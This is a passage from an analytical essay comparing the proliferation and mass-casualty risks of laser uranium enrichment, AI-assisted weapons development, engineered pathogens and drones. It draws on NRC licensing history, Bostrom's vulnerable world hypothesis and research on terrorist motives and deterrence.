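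The United States had about 115 million households, so a saving of two dollars a month for each could have reached almost $3 billion a year. If a nuclear attack on a city did $1 trillion of damage, for example, the added danger would outweigh the saving if the technology raised the yearly chance of such an attack by more than about 0.3 percentage points. If the damage were $10 trillion, an increase of 0.03 points would be enough. Slakey and Cohen may well have been right, but their conclusion depends on a change in probability that nobody has measured.

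In November 2010 Slakey filed a petition with the NRC on behalf of the American Physical Society (APS), the main professional body of American physicists. The petition was more modest than the *Nature* article. It asked the NRC to make every applicant for an enrichment or reprocessing plant assess "the proliferation risks that construction and operation of the proposed facility might pose", but not to block laser enrichment. Physics World's *US physicists call for change in nuclear licensing* reported that the society was worried about smaller and more efficient ways of enriching uranium in general. The society argued that the NRC looked at the relevant facts in separate parts of an application and never put them together.

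The NRC issued the Wilmington licence on 25 September 2012, while its staff were still reviewing the petition. In Scientific American's *U.S. Grants License for Laser-Powered Uranium Enrichment*, Acton called this "a tremendous failure of process" because the NRC had licensed an important new technology without a comprehensive proliferation assessment at any stage.

The NRC rejected the petition the following year and gave its reasons in *Nuclear Proliferation Assessment in Licensing Process for Enrichment or Reprocessing Facilities* (2013). It said that a company's assessment would tell the regulator little because companies have no access to secret intelligence, and that NRC rules already guard against theft of material and leaks of classified technology. It also held that the President, Congress and the State Department should consider whether a plant might tempt other countries to do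 the same, and that the question should not be settled in a hearing about one American plant.

The NRC also noted that the government had assessed SILEX in 1999, before allowing the technology to move from Australia to the United States. This partly answers Acton, but the NRC describes such assessments as focusing on whether the two governments can protect the technology and keep it out of military use. Even perfect protection would not reduce the demonstration effect, because a country inspired to develop its own version would not need to steal anything.

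Nearly 2,400 people had written to support the petition, according to APS (2013). The commissioners' one concession was to tell the agency's staff, in a memo, to review the rules periodically in case enrichment technologies that the NRC had not licensed before created new proliferation problems (Bavol, 2013, *Staff Requirements*).

Global Laser Enrichment had carried out its own assessment but kept it confidential. *Is America About to Launch a New Wave of Nuclear Proliferation?*, in The National Interest, cites an expert who saw the assessment and said it was seven pages long, including three pages of author biographies. Acton told the magazine that a four-page analysis was "insulting". In 2009 he had thought the plant's drawbacks almost certainly outweighed its benefits, but by the time he spoke to the magazine he accepted that a proper study might find the opposite.

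### Snyder's assessment

Ryan Snyder, a physicist at Princeton University, published the first detailed, independent study of what the new kind of laser plant would mean for proliferation, *A Proliferation Assessment of Third Generation Laser Uranium Enrichment Technology* (2016). He wrote that earlier attempts at laser enrichment had had "limited success", but concluded that the newer approach might give states a path to the bomb that is hard to detect.

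Space Daily's *Laser uranium enrichment technology* (2016) carried Princeton's summary of a researcher's policy conclusions about laser enrichment. A secret laser plant that could enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year might take up less space and use less energy than a plant of similar capacity with almost any current centrifuge. Inspectors and intelligence agencies who look for large buildings or heavy electricity use might therefore miss it. Many countries also have scientists who work with lasers for medicine, telecommunications and defence. Ordinary laser research could therefore give more countries nuclear latency, bringing them closer to being able to build a bomb whether or not they had decided to.

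Snyder expected laser enrichment to spread if someone showed that it worked commercially, because earlier enrichment technologies had spread. General Electric and Hitachi had decided to leave the project in April 2016, and he described the delay as "a second chance" to consider the risks.

Snyder's study is the best public evidence for the concern, but it is a model. The real SILEX process is secret, so he had to rely on assumptions about how a plant of this type would perform. His comparison with centrifuges is also narrower than some later accounts of it. *The Double-Edged Sword of Laser Enrichment*, a 2026 NTI article by Darby FitzSimmons, contrasts a laser plant sized for about one bomb a year with commercial centrifuge plants that cover tens of thousands of square metres and supply fuel for many reactors. A secret centrifuge plant for a few bombs would be far smaller, like the one Iran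 built inside a mountain near Qom, which American, British and French leaders revealed in 2009. The fair comparison is between two small plants. On Snyder's assumptions, the laser plant would still have an advantage, but a much smaller one.

### From a test loop to a licence

The Wilmington licence never led to a commercial plant. According to CSIS's *SILEX*, low uranium prices stalled the project, and it revived after the US Department of Energy offered Global Laser Enrichment its stock of depleted uranium, which is left over from earlier enrichment. Silex Systems, the Australian developer, now owns most of the company, and the uranium producer Cameco owns the rest.

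In 2025 Global Laser Enrichment ran a large demonstration at its test facility in Wilmington. The company said five months of enrichment had made it confident in the commercial process, and that it expected to make hundreds of kilograms of low-enriched uranium by the end of the year. World Nuclear News' *Laser enrichment technology moves to next level* reported that an outside firm then judged the technology to have reached level 6 on a nine-level readiness scale. Level 6 means that a prototype or pilot plant has worked in realistic conditions, and level 9 means that the complete system has operated successfully. The outside firm was not named, so others cannot easily judge its work.

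The new plant would be in Paducah, Kentucky, next to a former government enrichment site. Under a 2016 contract, it would process more than 200,000 tonnes of depleted uranium. The Kentucky governor's office put the cost at $1.76 billion in *Global Laser Enrichment Announces Single Largest Investment in Western Kentucky History* (2026).

Paducah is the second commercial laser enrichment plant that the NRC has licensed, though it may well be the first to operate. The NRC (2026) described it as the world's first when announcing the licence. The review took 16 months, and Newsroom America's *NRC Licenses World's First Commercial Laser Uranium Enrichment Plant in Kentucky* (2026) reported that this was twice as fast as past reviews of commercial enrichment plants. The NRC examined safety, security and the environment, which is different from the broad assessment of proliferation that the physicists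 had asked for.

The licence allows Paducah to produce up to 6 million standard units of enrichment work a year. American reactors use about 13 million, by NTI's figures, and American plants supply about 4.8 million. At full capacity, Paducah could more than double domestic output and meet nearly half of current demand. This is a stronger case for the technology than the one Slakey and Cohen attacked in 2010, because it rests more on reducing dependence on foreign suppliers than on cheaper electricity.

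The plant would enrich uranium to 8 percent at most, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC issues licence for world's first commercial laser enrichment plant* (2026). A typical weapon uses uranium enriched to around 90 percent. Even if the plant could enrich further, it would be in the United States, which already has thousands of nuclear weapons. Paducah matters to proliferation mainly because it could show that laser enrichment succeeds commercially, which it has not yet done. The company has started to prepare the site but has not made a final decision to invest. NTI gives its target as 2030.

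CSIS and NTI both support civilian use of laser enrichment but warn about its spread. NTI writes that the technology would "certainly lower the barrier for a motivated actor", though it expects a secret programme to remain technically demanding. CSIS is more careful about the evidence, noting that few independent tests of the company's claims exist and that many current arguments rely on outdated studies of earlier laser methods. It calls for a comprehensive public assessment of the proliferation risks, as the APS did about 15 years earlier.

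### How hard it would be to copy

Most attempts to develop laser enrichment have failed. The United States began large programmes in the 1970s and largely abandoned them when the technical problems proved too great. Slakey himself told NPR in 2010 that more than a dozen nations had tried and most had given up, according to a reprint by GENI.

These failures show that laser enrichment is hard, but some projects failed because they could not compete with other ways of making reactor fuel. A government that wants a few bombs does not have to make a profit, so it can accept high costs and frequent breakdowns that would ruin a commercial plant. The 2025 demonstration also makes the record of failure less reassuring, since a state that starts now would know that one group of engineers had got the process to work on a large scale.

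Global Laser Enrichment has had advantages that a secret programme would lack. It has attracted more than $550 million in private investment, could hire specialists openly, and had the support of two governments. It still has no commercial plant, almost two decades after it was formed in 2007. A weapons programme could be much smaller and would not need to satisfy an American regulator, but its engineers would have to solve many of the same problems without being able to ask for help.

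It is also unclear whether SILEX can make weapons-grade uranium. The National Interest reported that the process might suit reactor fuel but be too cumbersome for the much higher enrichment a bomb needs. Snyder's model supports the opposite conclusion. Neither source is conclusive, because the people who know are bound by secrecy. It would be unwise to assume that SILEX cannot make weapons-grade uranium, but the doubt is a reason for caution about estimates of how quickly a state could get a bomb. The National Interest suggested that laser enrichment could cut the time Iran would need to produce enough material from a few months to a few weeks, but Iran would first need a working laser plant of sufficient size.

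Many more engineers understand centrifuges than laser enrichment. In a confidential assessment, Global Laser Enrichment reportedly concluded that the main barrier to the spread of the SILEX laser process was its "significantly greater technological difficulty" compared with centrifuges. The company stood to benefit from that conclusion, but CSIS and NTI also describe laser enrichment as highly demanding. A state would have little reason to choose the harder method unless it thought that a centrifuge plant would be discovered or that it could not get centrifuge parts. Lasers therefore add most to the risk of proliferation where efforts to stop the spread of centrifuges are working.

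The US government classified the SILEX process in 2001, although a private company owned it. The National Interest described it as probably the only privately held information the government had classified. Supporters argue that secrecy and export controls will keep the technology from spreading.

Classification delayed the spread of centrifuges but did not prevent it. In the 1970s the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took secret centrifuge designs from the Netherlands, where he had worked for a supplier to a European enrichment company. Pakistan used them in its weapons programme, and Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. However, Libya bought much of what it needed and still never got a working enrichment plant, so a country that has the designs can still be far from producing enriched uranium.

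### Secret laser programmes in the past

Some states have tried laser enrichment in secret. The National Interest reported that Iraq and South Korea once had covert programmes, and that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, described Iran's attempts in 2003 and 2004. An American research group, the Institute for Science and International Security, later cited satellite images and other open sources as evidence that Iran's programme might still be active.

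None of the three is known to have produced enough material for a bomb by this method. Iraq made little progress with lasers and put far more effort into other ways of enriching uranium. South Korea told the IAEA in 2004 that some of its scientists had used lasers to enrich a tiny amount of uranium in a laboratory in 2000. It said the government had not authorised the research, and inspectors found no sign that the work had continued.

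These cases all predate the SILEX demonstration, so they are weak evidence of how well a state would do with the newer technology. They do show that the fear of secret laser plants has some basis in what governments have done. Even in South Korea, an American ally with a large civilian nuclear industry, scientists hid their experiments from inspectors for several years. Any programme that has stayed secret would be missing from this record.

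### Whether AI lowers the nuclear barriers

A country now needs skilled staff to design a bomb and conceal the work, but Allison and Herzog argue that large language models may soon provide some of that expertise. They add that by 2025 models were showing competence in specialised scientific and engineering tasks that had once required human experts.

They argue that the spread of nuclear weapons will depend increasingly on a race between technologies that help states build a bomb and technologies that help others detect the effort. They simulated several versions of this race. In the "Limited AI" version, progress in bomb-building technologies levels off. In the "Transformative AI" version, it grows almost exponentially and removes important constraints on building a bomb. If AI helps those who hide weapons programmes sooner than those who search for them, governments become steadily less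 certain about who is close to a bomb.

The simulations show how such a race could turn out, but not which version is realistic. AI models have improved much since 2025, which counts against the idea that their technical knowledge would soon stop growing. But even with a model that could answer every question about enrichment, a user would still need uranium and a plant. Allison and Herzog themselves attribute past success in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons to the need for the material and the visibility of the plants, and better advice affects these less than it affects the need for experts.

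AI may nonetheless matter more for laser enrichment than for centrifuges. If a lack of expertise is one of the main things that keeps states from building a laser plant, AI could make building one easier by supplying that expertise. AI and laser enrichment could then reinforce each other, much as AI and DNA synthesis do. This is speculative. Nobody appears to have published a nuclear equivalent of the laboratory trials in biology, for good reasons of safety and secrecy, and those trials found that AI helped far more with written problems than with practical work.

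AI could help terrorists even without any enrichment. The Frontier Model Forum thinks the most important question is whether advanced AI could significantly help someone steal nuclear material or sabotage a nuclear facility. The experts it consulted stressed that the answer depends on the physical and technical barriers that have stopped such people before. Sabotage could spread radiation but would not give anyone a bomb. Lackner and Kara have studied whether AI could help attackers at each phase, from choosing a target to carrying out the attack. VCDNP recommends concentrating on the security of materials and facilities, which would protect against thieves with or without AI.

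Based on the published assessments, AI probably lowers the knowledge barrier to nuclear weapons somewhat, and more for a state with factories and engineers than for a small group. None of the assessments gives good evidence that AI has lowered the material barrier.

### Who is helped

The table sets out what laser enrichment would do to each barrier if it worked as well as its critics fear.

| Barrier | Likely effect of laser enrichment |
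|---|---|
| Materials | Gives a state another way to make highly enriched uranium, but it still needs uranium to process |
| Equipment | Smaller plant, though suitable lasers are hard to obtain |
| Money | Possibly lower costs, which no commercial plant has yet confirmed |
| Knowledge | Higher than for centrifuges, at least for now |
| Delivery | None |
| Secrecy | Easier to hide a plant |

The clearest advantage of laser enrichment is secrecy, which matters most to a state that has capable engineers, wants a bomb or the option of one, and expects other governments to try to stop it. CSIS names Iran as an example, along with future proliferators that have advanced industries. Such a state might get a bomb without lasers, but lasers would give it a better chance of finishing before anyone noticed and leave other governments less time to respond.

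Some countries might move closer to a bomb without intending to. Cohen told The National Interest that cheap enrichment could persuade a country to make its own reactor fuel instead of importing it. A later government that wanted a weapon could then build one more easily. Such a plant would be public and probably under inspection, so it is less alarming than a hidden one, but it could spread to more countries.

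How far laser enrichment spreads will depend on politics as well as engineering. Mintz and Sharp (2026) point out in *Balancing global uranium enrichment needs and proliferation risks* that the Trump administration insists on no enrichment in Iran but has become more tolerant of it elsewhere. In late 2025 the White House announced support for a process leading to civilian enrichment in South Korea, and a planned nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia appears to leave open the possibility of enrichment there. If more governments come to regard enrichment as a normal part of nuclear power, a state with nuclear weapons ambitions will find it easier to justify an enrichment plant, whether or not it uses lasers.

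Laser enrichment gives terrorists almost no direct help in obtaining nuclear weapons. CSIS calls the barriers "prohibitive" for non-state actors, because handling the uranium and running the lasers are far beyond their abilities. Terrorists would benefit only indirectly, if laser enrichment led more states to hold weapons-grade material and one of those states guarded it badly or gave some away.

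Laser enrichment thus poses a different kind of danger from drones or engineered pathogens, which people fear might give many small groups, or even individuals, a power that only states used to have. Laser enrichment concerns perhaps a few dozen governments, most of which do not want nuclear weapons. But the technology could do great harm even if it helped only a few of them, because one more nuclear-armed state could threaten its neighbours for decades and might lead some of them to seek weapons of their own.

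## Who gains from each technology, and who would want to use it?

Drones help militias and weaker states most, because these groups can obtain drones in bulk and have uses for them. AI and cheap synthetic DNA probably help people with some training in biology most, and laser enrichment mainly helps technically advanced states. But very few people would want to start a pandemic, because it could kill their own side. Pandemic weapons could do the most harm but may therefore have the fewest willing users, and any ranking of the three dangers depends on how many such users there are.

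### The barriers side by side

The table compares what an attacker would need to kill thousands of people with each weapon.

| Barrier | Drones | Engineered pathogen | Nuclear weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials | Mostly ordinary commercial parts, in very large numbers | Restricted samples, or DNA from suppliers who may check the order | Highly enriched uranium or plutonium |
| Equipment | Workshops and storage | A laboratory | An enrichment plant, or a reactor and a chemical plant |
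| Money | Rises with the number of drones | Modest for a laboratory, uncertain for a whole project | Billions of dollars for a full programme |
| Knowledge | Largely in software, which people can copy | Practical skill as well as facts | Basic physics is public, but enrichment is difficult |
| Delivery | Part of the weapon, but range is short | Difficult, though less so if the disease spreads by itself | A separate problem, and hardest over long distances |
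| Secrecy | Difficult with large numbers | Easier, because a project can be small | Difficult, though lasers might make it easier |

Money is seldom the main obstacle to a biological weapon. Aum Shinrikyo had access to hundreds of millions of dollars from its followers, according to Peter Bergen's article in CTC Sentinel (2026), but its biological attacks failed.

### Expertise and materials

*AI and cheap weapons* argues that AI should lower the barrier to biological weapons more than the barrier to nuclear ones, because even a nuclear programme that got its expertise for free would still face "the irreducible physical costs of enrichment". An AI model can give the same advice to anyone with access to it, and the essay argues that some non-state groups could already afford a laboratory and a starting sample. As evidence, it cites Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda. Al-Qaeda built a laboratory in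 Afghanistan before 2001 but could not produce a biological weapon in it.

Developers may also give an AI model the knowledge to offer dangerous advice without meaning to, because the same knowledge is useful in medical research. Once someone publishes the model for anyone to download, no government can recall every copy. Uranium is easier to control, because a government that has lost track of some can still guard the rest.

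The essay exaggerates when it claims that technical help would have made Aum's weapons "many orders of magnitude more lethal". The cult's chemical attack in Tokyo killed 13 people, so an attack even three orders of magnitude more lethal would have killed 13,000. Aum had recruited trained scientists, and some of what they lacked was probably practical skill rather than information. In the laboratory trials, AI helped much less with practical work than with written problems, so easy access to expert advice will not necessarily make weapons that depend on expertise easy to build.

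Drones depend on both expertise and materials. The software for autonomous flight is difficult to write but easy to copy, so one leak from an army or a company could give many groups software that took years to develop. AI does much less to reduce the number of motors, batteries and explosives an attacker must buy, or the space needed to store them. For a mass attack, this need for materials makes drones more like nuclear weapons than the low price of a single drone suggests.

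Expertise can also reduce the need for industry. A state that mastered laser enrichment might need a smaller plant than it would with centrifuges. In biology, getting materials can be a barrier even for someone with good advice, because a supplier may refuse a suspicious order. The essay's distinction is a good guide to where AI will help first, but not to how far each barrier will fall.

### Four kinds of actor

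The next table gives the barrier most likely to stop each kind of actor today. The entries are judgements based on the evidence about each technology, and some actors will be exceptions.

| Actor | Mass drone attack | Engineered pathogen | Nuclear weapon through laser enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | Labour, since one person can prepare only so many drones | Practical skill | Materials and equipment |
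| Terrorist group | Secrecy while it collects large numbers | Practical skill, which is harder to learn in hiding | Materials and equipment |
| State-backed militia | Supply of advanced models | Specialist staff and laboratories | Materials, which a sponsor has strong reasons to keep |
| State | Reliable autonomy | Testing and production | Mastery of the laser process, and secrecy |

Militias gain more from drones than from the other technologies. They control territory, so they have less to hide than a terrorist cell, and they do not always need a sponsor. WiredGov's *Learning the Wrong Lessons?*, a commentary on jihadist groups, reports that much of these groups' equipment is cheap and is either bought as parts from legitimate sellers or looted from nearby wars. It describes weapons leaking out of Sudan, including loitering munitions, drones that circle an area before they attack. War zones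 do not offer a comparable supply of enriched uranium or of scientists who can engineer a pathogen.

The education of known terrorists also suits them better to drones than to biological weapons. Bergen and a colleague studied 79 jihadists behind five major attacks and found that more than half had attended university. More than half of those had scientific or technical degrees, and engineering was the most popular subject. A later study of 335 militants with various ideologies also found that engineering was much more common than any other subject among those who had been to university. An engineering degree is better preparation for building drones than for working with viruses, although Bergen cites these findings to show that terrorists could use AI and synthetic biology.

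Someone working alone could in principle gain the most from AI advice, because they have no colleagues to ask. But if the FBI was right about the anthrax letters, the best-known biological attack by an individual was carried out by a specialist who already had access to a government laboratory. To put an untrained person in the same position, AI would have to make up for their lack of expertise and a laboratory, as well as their lack of colleagues.

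### Bostrom's vulnerable world

A technology that enough people can use may be disastrous even if very few people want to cause mass destruction. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, makes this argument through an imaginary history of the atomic bomb.

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb later turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

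Szilard might have tried to keep the discovery secret, but persuading other physicists to stop publishing would have meant telling them why, which would have spread the idea. A government could have closed the physics departments, but students would have wondered what the danger was, and some would have worked it out. Banning glass, metal and batteries would have been nearly impossible. In the more optimistic version of Bostrom's scenario, people destroy many cities, and the survivors live under strict surveillance without electricity or glass. In the more pessimistic version, society collapses.

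Bostrom hypothesises that some level of technology would make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changed how it governs itself. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall in global output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He assumes that police cannot reliably stop small groups before they act, that states cannot reliably solve global problems together, and that people's motives vary widely. He also assumes that a few people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would act to destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly as a result. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

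The argument depends mainly on a simple calculation. If *N* people have the ability and each independently has a chance *p* of trying in a given year, the chance of at least one attempt that year is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. The table uses an assumed *p* of one in a million.

| People with the ability | Chance of at least one attempt in a year |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 10% |
| 1 million | 63% |
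| 10 million | More than 99.9% |

The amount of destruction depends on the weapon. Bostrom imagines that five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb in a year. He thinks most cities might survive in that world, although a rich terrorist group would become much more dangerous. He thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years if the same team could instead make a disease that killed billions after a single release.

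Drones would have to be far easier to use than such a disease to be as dangerous on this measure. Fifteen percent of humanity is about 1.2 billion people, so it would take 12,000 very large drone attacks, each killing 100,000 people, to kill as many.

Laser enrichment raises a different problem, because only states could use it. Bostrom has a separate category for technologies that give powerful actors an incentive to do enormous damage. His example is a world in which a nuclear power could avoid retaliation by striking first. Fear could then start a war even if nobody wanted to destroy civilisation. One more small nuclear arsenal would fall well short of his threshold for devastation, but it could lead to more crises in which leaders must decide whether to strike first.

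The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that technology is moving the world towards easily made weapons of this kind, and warned against relying too much on governance. The astronomer Milan Ćirković suggested reducing the number of people with apocalyptic motives through deradicalisation. Halving *p* would reduce the expected number of attempts as much as halving *N*, but it's hard to deradicalise people whom nobody has identified.

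### How rare is the motive?

The best evidence that the motive for biological attacks is rare comes from people who already have relevant training. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that the United States awards nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in biological and biomedical sciences, yet biological attacks are extremely rare. At that rate, the country would have trained about 250,000 people since 2001. If one of them were an attacker, the same proportion of 100 million people would be 400 attackers.

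That calculation is only illustrative. Many biologists could not make a weapon, so inability may partly explain the lack of attacks. There is also no reason to think that people with doctorates are typical of the public. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that cheaper biotechnology could make the pool of capable people thousands or millions of times larger, and so more likely to include someone who wants to kill everyone. Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks*, quotes this argument at the start of a critique of Ord's views on biological risk. Ord's weakest assumption is the size of the pool, because the laboratory trials give no reason to believe that millions of people are close to being able to make a pandemic pathogen.

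The most detailed study of the motive is by Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*. They think it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's 8 billion people want to exterminate humanity, for reasons that include severe delusions and personal despair. But it is much harder for one person to do this than for a group, and a group's members would nearly all have to share the aim. They identify three beliefs that could unite such a group:

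- The world is so corrupt that someone must destroy it to make way for a better one. Aum Shinrikyo is an example.
- Humanity, or at least its civilisation, must go so that the rest of nature can flourish.
- Ending all human life would be the surest way to end suffering. Kallenborn and Ackerman know of no violent group that has adopted this view.

Even these beliefs limit the choice of weapon. A radical environmental group called RISE wanted to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a few chosen survivors, so it had no use for a method that left the planet uninhabitable.

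Kallenborn and Ackerman think biological weapons are the only existing weapons that terrorists could even plausibly obtain and that could directly threaten humanity. A terrorist group might one day get a nuclear bomb, but not the large number needed to threaten humanity. Overall, they think terrorism is extremely unlikely to cause harm on this scale in the near to medium term.

Their point about groups weakens Bostrom's argument where a weapon requires a team. A person with apocalyptic aims who needs four skilled partners has to recruit them, and anyone approached might go to the police. Bostrom anticipates this objection and argues that Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them. That is convincing for Aum. But al-Qaeda claims to fight on behalf of Muslims, and a disease that killed billions would kill a great many of them. Its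 interest in a local weapon is therefore weak evidence that it would start a pandemic.

### Which weapons are useful?

Most people who use weapons aren't trying to kill as many people as possible. A government or an armed group usually wants an opponent to give something up or leave it alone. It can threaten to continue an attack until the opponent gives in, but this wouldn't work with a pandemic, because the attacker couldn't stop it. It can threaten to start a pandemic, but the opponent may not believe that it would risk infecting its own people.

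Choussat argues that biological weapons are too destructive to be useful, because they threaten the side that releases them, and too slow and invisible to have an immediate effect. He says chemical weapons cause great fear but limited destruction, so their user risks severe retaliation for a small gain. He argues that drones could besiege a whole city and stay within it.

According to Choussat, the countries with the most to gain are therefore weaker states without nuclear weapons that want to deter a stronger enemy. The United States and China may be first to build fully autonomous drones, but he thinks such weapons would not greatly change the balance between nuclear powers.

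Choussat is right that drones are easier to aim than a disease, but his case for them as a deterrent is weaker. A state that used drones to massacre a city's people could expect retaliation as severe as for a chemical attack. Drones would avoid the weakness he sees in chemical weapons only if they could kill far more people, which nobody has shown. They may also be hard to control. A commenter on *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology* pointed out that it is hard to make a fully autonomous weapon attack only what its owner wants attacked at that moment.

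Terrorists have further reasons to avoid complicated weapons. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* describes terrorist groups as conservative, because a failed operation can expose their networks, alienate their supporters and bring state retaliation. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* (Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin, 2026) also finds that terrorists have favoured technology that is cheap, reliable and easy to adapt. It warns of "false affordance", in which a tool seems to give its user an ability that it does not. A group could waste years on a biological weapon because a chatbot made the work look easy, although the group's attempts might still hurt people.

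AI also makes simpler attacks easier. *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* argues that the same help with planning applies to bombs and cyberattacks, so AI has not yet much changed which weapon an attacker would choose. Some evidence for this comes from Nigeria. Bergen cites a July 2026 study by Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University, who interviewed 27 former members of the militant group Boko Haram. They had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives, and Islamic State members had trained them in person. None of this work involved weapons of mass destruction.

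If contagious weapons are useless to most people, the remaining danger comes from apocalyptic groups, reckless states and error. *AI and cheap weapons* similarly argues that mirror life is too destructive to be of practical use to most actors, but that a poor dictatorship could develop it as a last-resort deterrent, or a cult could release it without understanding the consequences.

Past weapons programmes give good reason to take the risk from states and from accidents seriously. The Soviet Union built a smallpox weapon despite the danger to its own population, and continued its biological programme after joining the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons. The National Defense University credits treaties, export controls and sanctions with making these programmes much less attractive to most states, though not necessarily to all. A state's programme can also kill its own citizens by accident,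 as the anthrax release at Sverdlovsk did.

### Al-Qaeda's continuing interest

Al-Qaeda is the best-documented case of a terrorist group that wanted several kinds of weapons of mass destruction for political reasons. According to Harmouch, Osama bin Laden called acquiring them a religious duty, and his deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri, oversaw the nuclear and biological work. In the 1990s the group paid $1.5 million for uranium in Sudan, and a test in Cyprus reportedly found it genuine. But the uranium was not necessarily weapons-grade, and al-Qaeda could not enrich it. In Afghanistan the group recruited a Pakistani microbiologist and a US-trained Malaysian army captain to set up a laboratory.

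Harmouch argues that al-Qaeda still intends to acquire weapons of mass destruction and that conditions now favour this aim. The group has regained safe havens, American intelligence agencies can see less of what it does, and useful technology has spread. In June 2025 Ibrahim al-Qosi, a senior figure in its Yemeni branch, repeated an earlier promise of attacks on the United States that would surpass those of 11 September 2001. Harmouch also cites recent publications in which al-Qaeda reaffirms its wish for weapons of mass destruction.

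Such statements are evidence of interest but not of a working programme, and al-Qaeda's leaders have exaggerated before. In November 2001 bin Laden told a Pakistani journalist that the group had chemical and nuclear weapons "as deterrent". Bergen thinks bin Laden's earlier claim to have material for a nuclear bomb was almost certainly false.

Analysts disagree about why al-Qaeda never carried out such an attack. *AI and cheap weapons* attributes this to gaps in the group's technical understanding. Harmouch argues that the group had the technical ability but was stopped by the American-led campaign that destroyed its laboratories and killed or captured its specialists. If Harmouch is right, a decline in intelligence work could increase the risk more than better chatbots would.

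In an older thesis, *Constituency Constraints on Violence*, the US Air Force officer Browne argued that al-Qaeda was unlikely to use a weapon of mass destruction because it feared alienating the people whose support it sought. Neither AI nor gene editing would remove that risk. A 2010 paper from Harvard's Belfer Center suggested that the group's leaders had aims too large for a relatively easy attack to satisfy, although it added that counterterrorism had probably disrupted their programmes.

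Al-Qaeda currently appears to distinguish between weapons it would use and those it would mainly hold as a threat. In a March 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, Harmouch examines the writings of Saif al-Adel, the group's de facto leader. Al-Adel recommends drones for regular use, as an alternative to operations that take a lot of money and many fighters, and some affiliates have already experimented with them. He discusses weapons of mass destruction as the only credible way to restrain great powers, which resembles a state's argument for a nuclear deterrent.

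### Retaliation and blame

Fear of retaliation has divided al-Qaeda. Before the 2001 attacks, several senior members warned bin Laden that if the group struck the United States, it would face an overwhelming response and lose its sanctuary in Afghanistan. He overruled them, and both predictions came true. In 2013 al-Zawahiri, who by then led the group, told its branches to avoid mass-casualty attacks and protect civilians. Al-Adel instead concludes from 2001 that a group must time large attacks carefully. Harmouch therefore sees the lack of major attacks on Western targets since 2019 as a delay rather than a change in the group's intentions.

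The threat of retaliation is stronger against those who have more to lose. A government can lose its country and a militia can lose its territory, but a small cell has little to bomb, and an attacker who expects to die may not care about punishment at all. The actors who are easiest to deter are also the ones best able to build these weapons. That is somewhat reassuring as long as practical barriers keep small groups and individuals from building them too.

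Deterrence also requires the victim to know whom to punish. The 2001 anthrax letters contained slogans such as "Death to America" and looked like the work of jihadists, but years later the FBI blamed an American government scientist. The fear the letters caused helped lead to the war in Iraq, so a mistaken response to an attack can do far more harm than the attack itself.

A biological attack may be the hardest to attribute, because people can mistake it for a natural outbreak, as health officials did in Oregon in 1984. Drones leave wreckage, but investigators may not be able to tell who assembled a drone from commercial parts. A state can also supply drones to a militia and deny responsibility for what the militia does. Giving the militia a nuclear weapon would be much riskier for the state, because investigators would have only nine possible makers to consider.

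However, an anonymous attack cannot force anyone to meet a demand, because the victim doesn't know who is making it. Anonymity is most useful to someone who only wants to kill, or to a state that wants to weaken an enemy quietly. A terrorist group might also hope its victim would blame a rival country. Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that trying to provoke a nuclear war in this way would be unreliable, because it depends on political leaders reacting as the group expects.

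### How willingness changes the ranking

The invented figures below show how much depends on the share of capable people who would attack. They assume that every attempt succeeds.

| Invented figures | People able | Share who attack each year | Attacks per year | Deaths per attack | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drones | 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 20 | 2,000 |
| Pathogen, if more are willing | 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 0.001 | 10 million | 10,000 |
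| Pathogen, if fewer are willing | 1,000 | 1 in 10 million | 0.0001 | 10 million | 1,000 |

The pathogen is five times as dangerous as the drones if there is one willing attacker in a million, but half as dangerous if there is one in 10 million. Nobody could tell from the historical record which share is correct, because the first implies an attack every 1,000 years on average and the second an attack every 10,000 years.

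The calculation also treats ability and willingness as unrelated, although each can affect the other. Security checks may keep some dangerous people out of the best laboratories. But a group determined to make a weapon can recruit or train people to do it, as Aum Shinrikyo did, so the few people who want a pathogen may be more likely than average to acquire the skills. The number of potential users could also rise if the weapon became more useful. *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* warns that some actors would find biological weapons more attractive if they could ever be made selective.

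Nuclear weapons do not fit this table, because many more governments might want to own one than to use one. The most important unknowns about laser enrichment are how many governments would build a bomb if they thought they could finish it in secret, and how often a later crisis would tempt one of them to use it.

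## How well can each threat be detected, defended against or controlled?

Governments have the strictest controls on nuclear material and the most active defences against drones. Ukraine stops more than four fifths of the long-range drones that Russia launches, but a city without Ukraine's network of defences would stop far fewer. Inspectors and export controls make it hard, though not impossible, to enrich uranium in secret. The treaty against biological weapons is weak and preparing them leaves few signs, but vaccines and protective equipment can save many lives even after an outbreak has begun. For a country at peace, extra effort probably does most good against pathogens, partly because it also protects people from natural disease.

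| Stage | Drones | Pathogens | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping acquisition | Controls on explosives and military models | Laboratory security, DNA screening, AI safeguards | Guarded material, export controls |
| Detecting preparation | Police and intelligence work | Intelligence, warnings from suppliers and AI companies | Inspections, satellites, intelligence |
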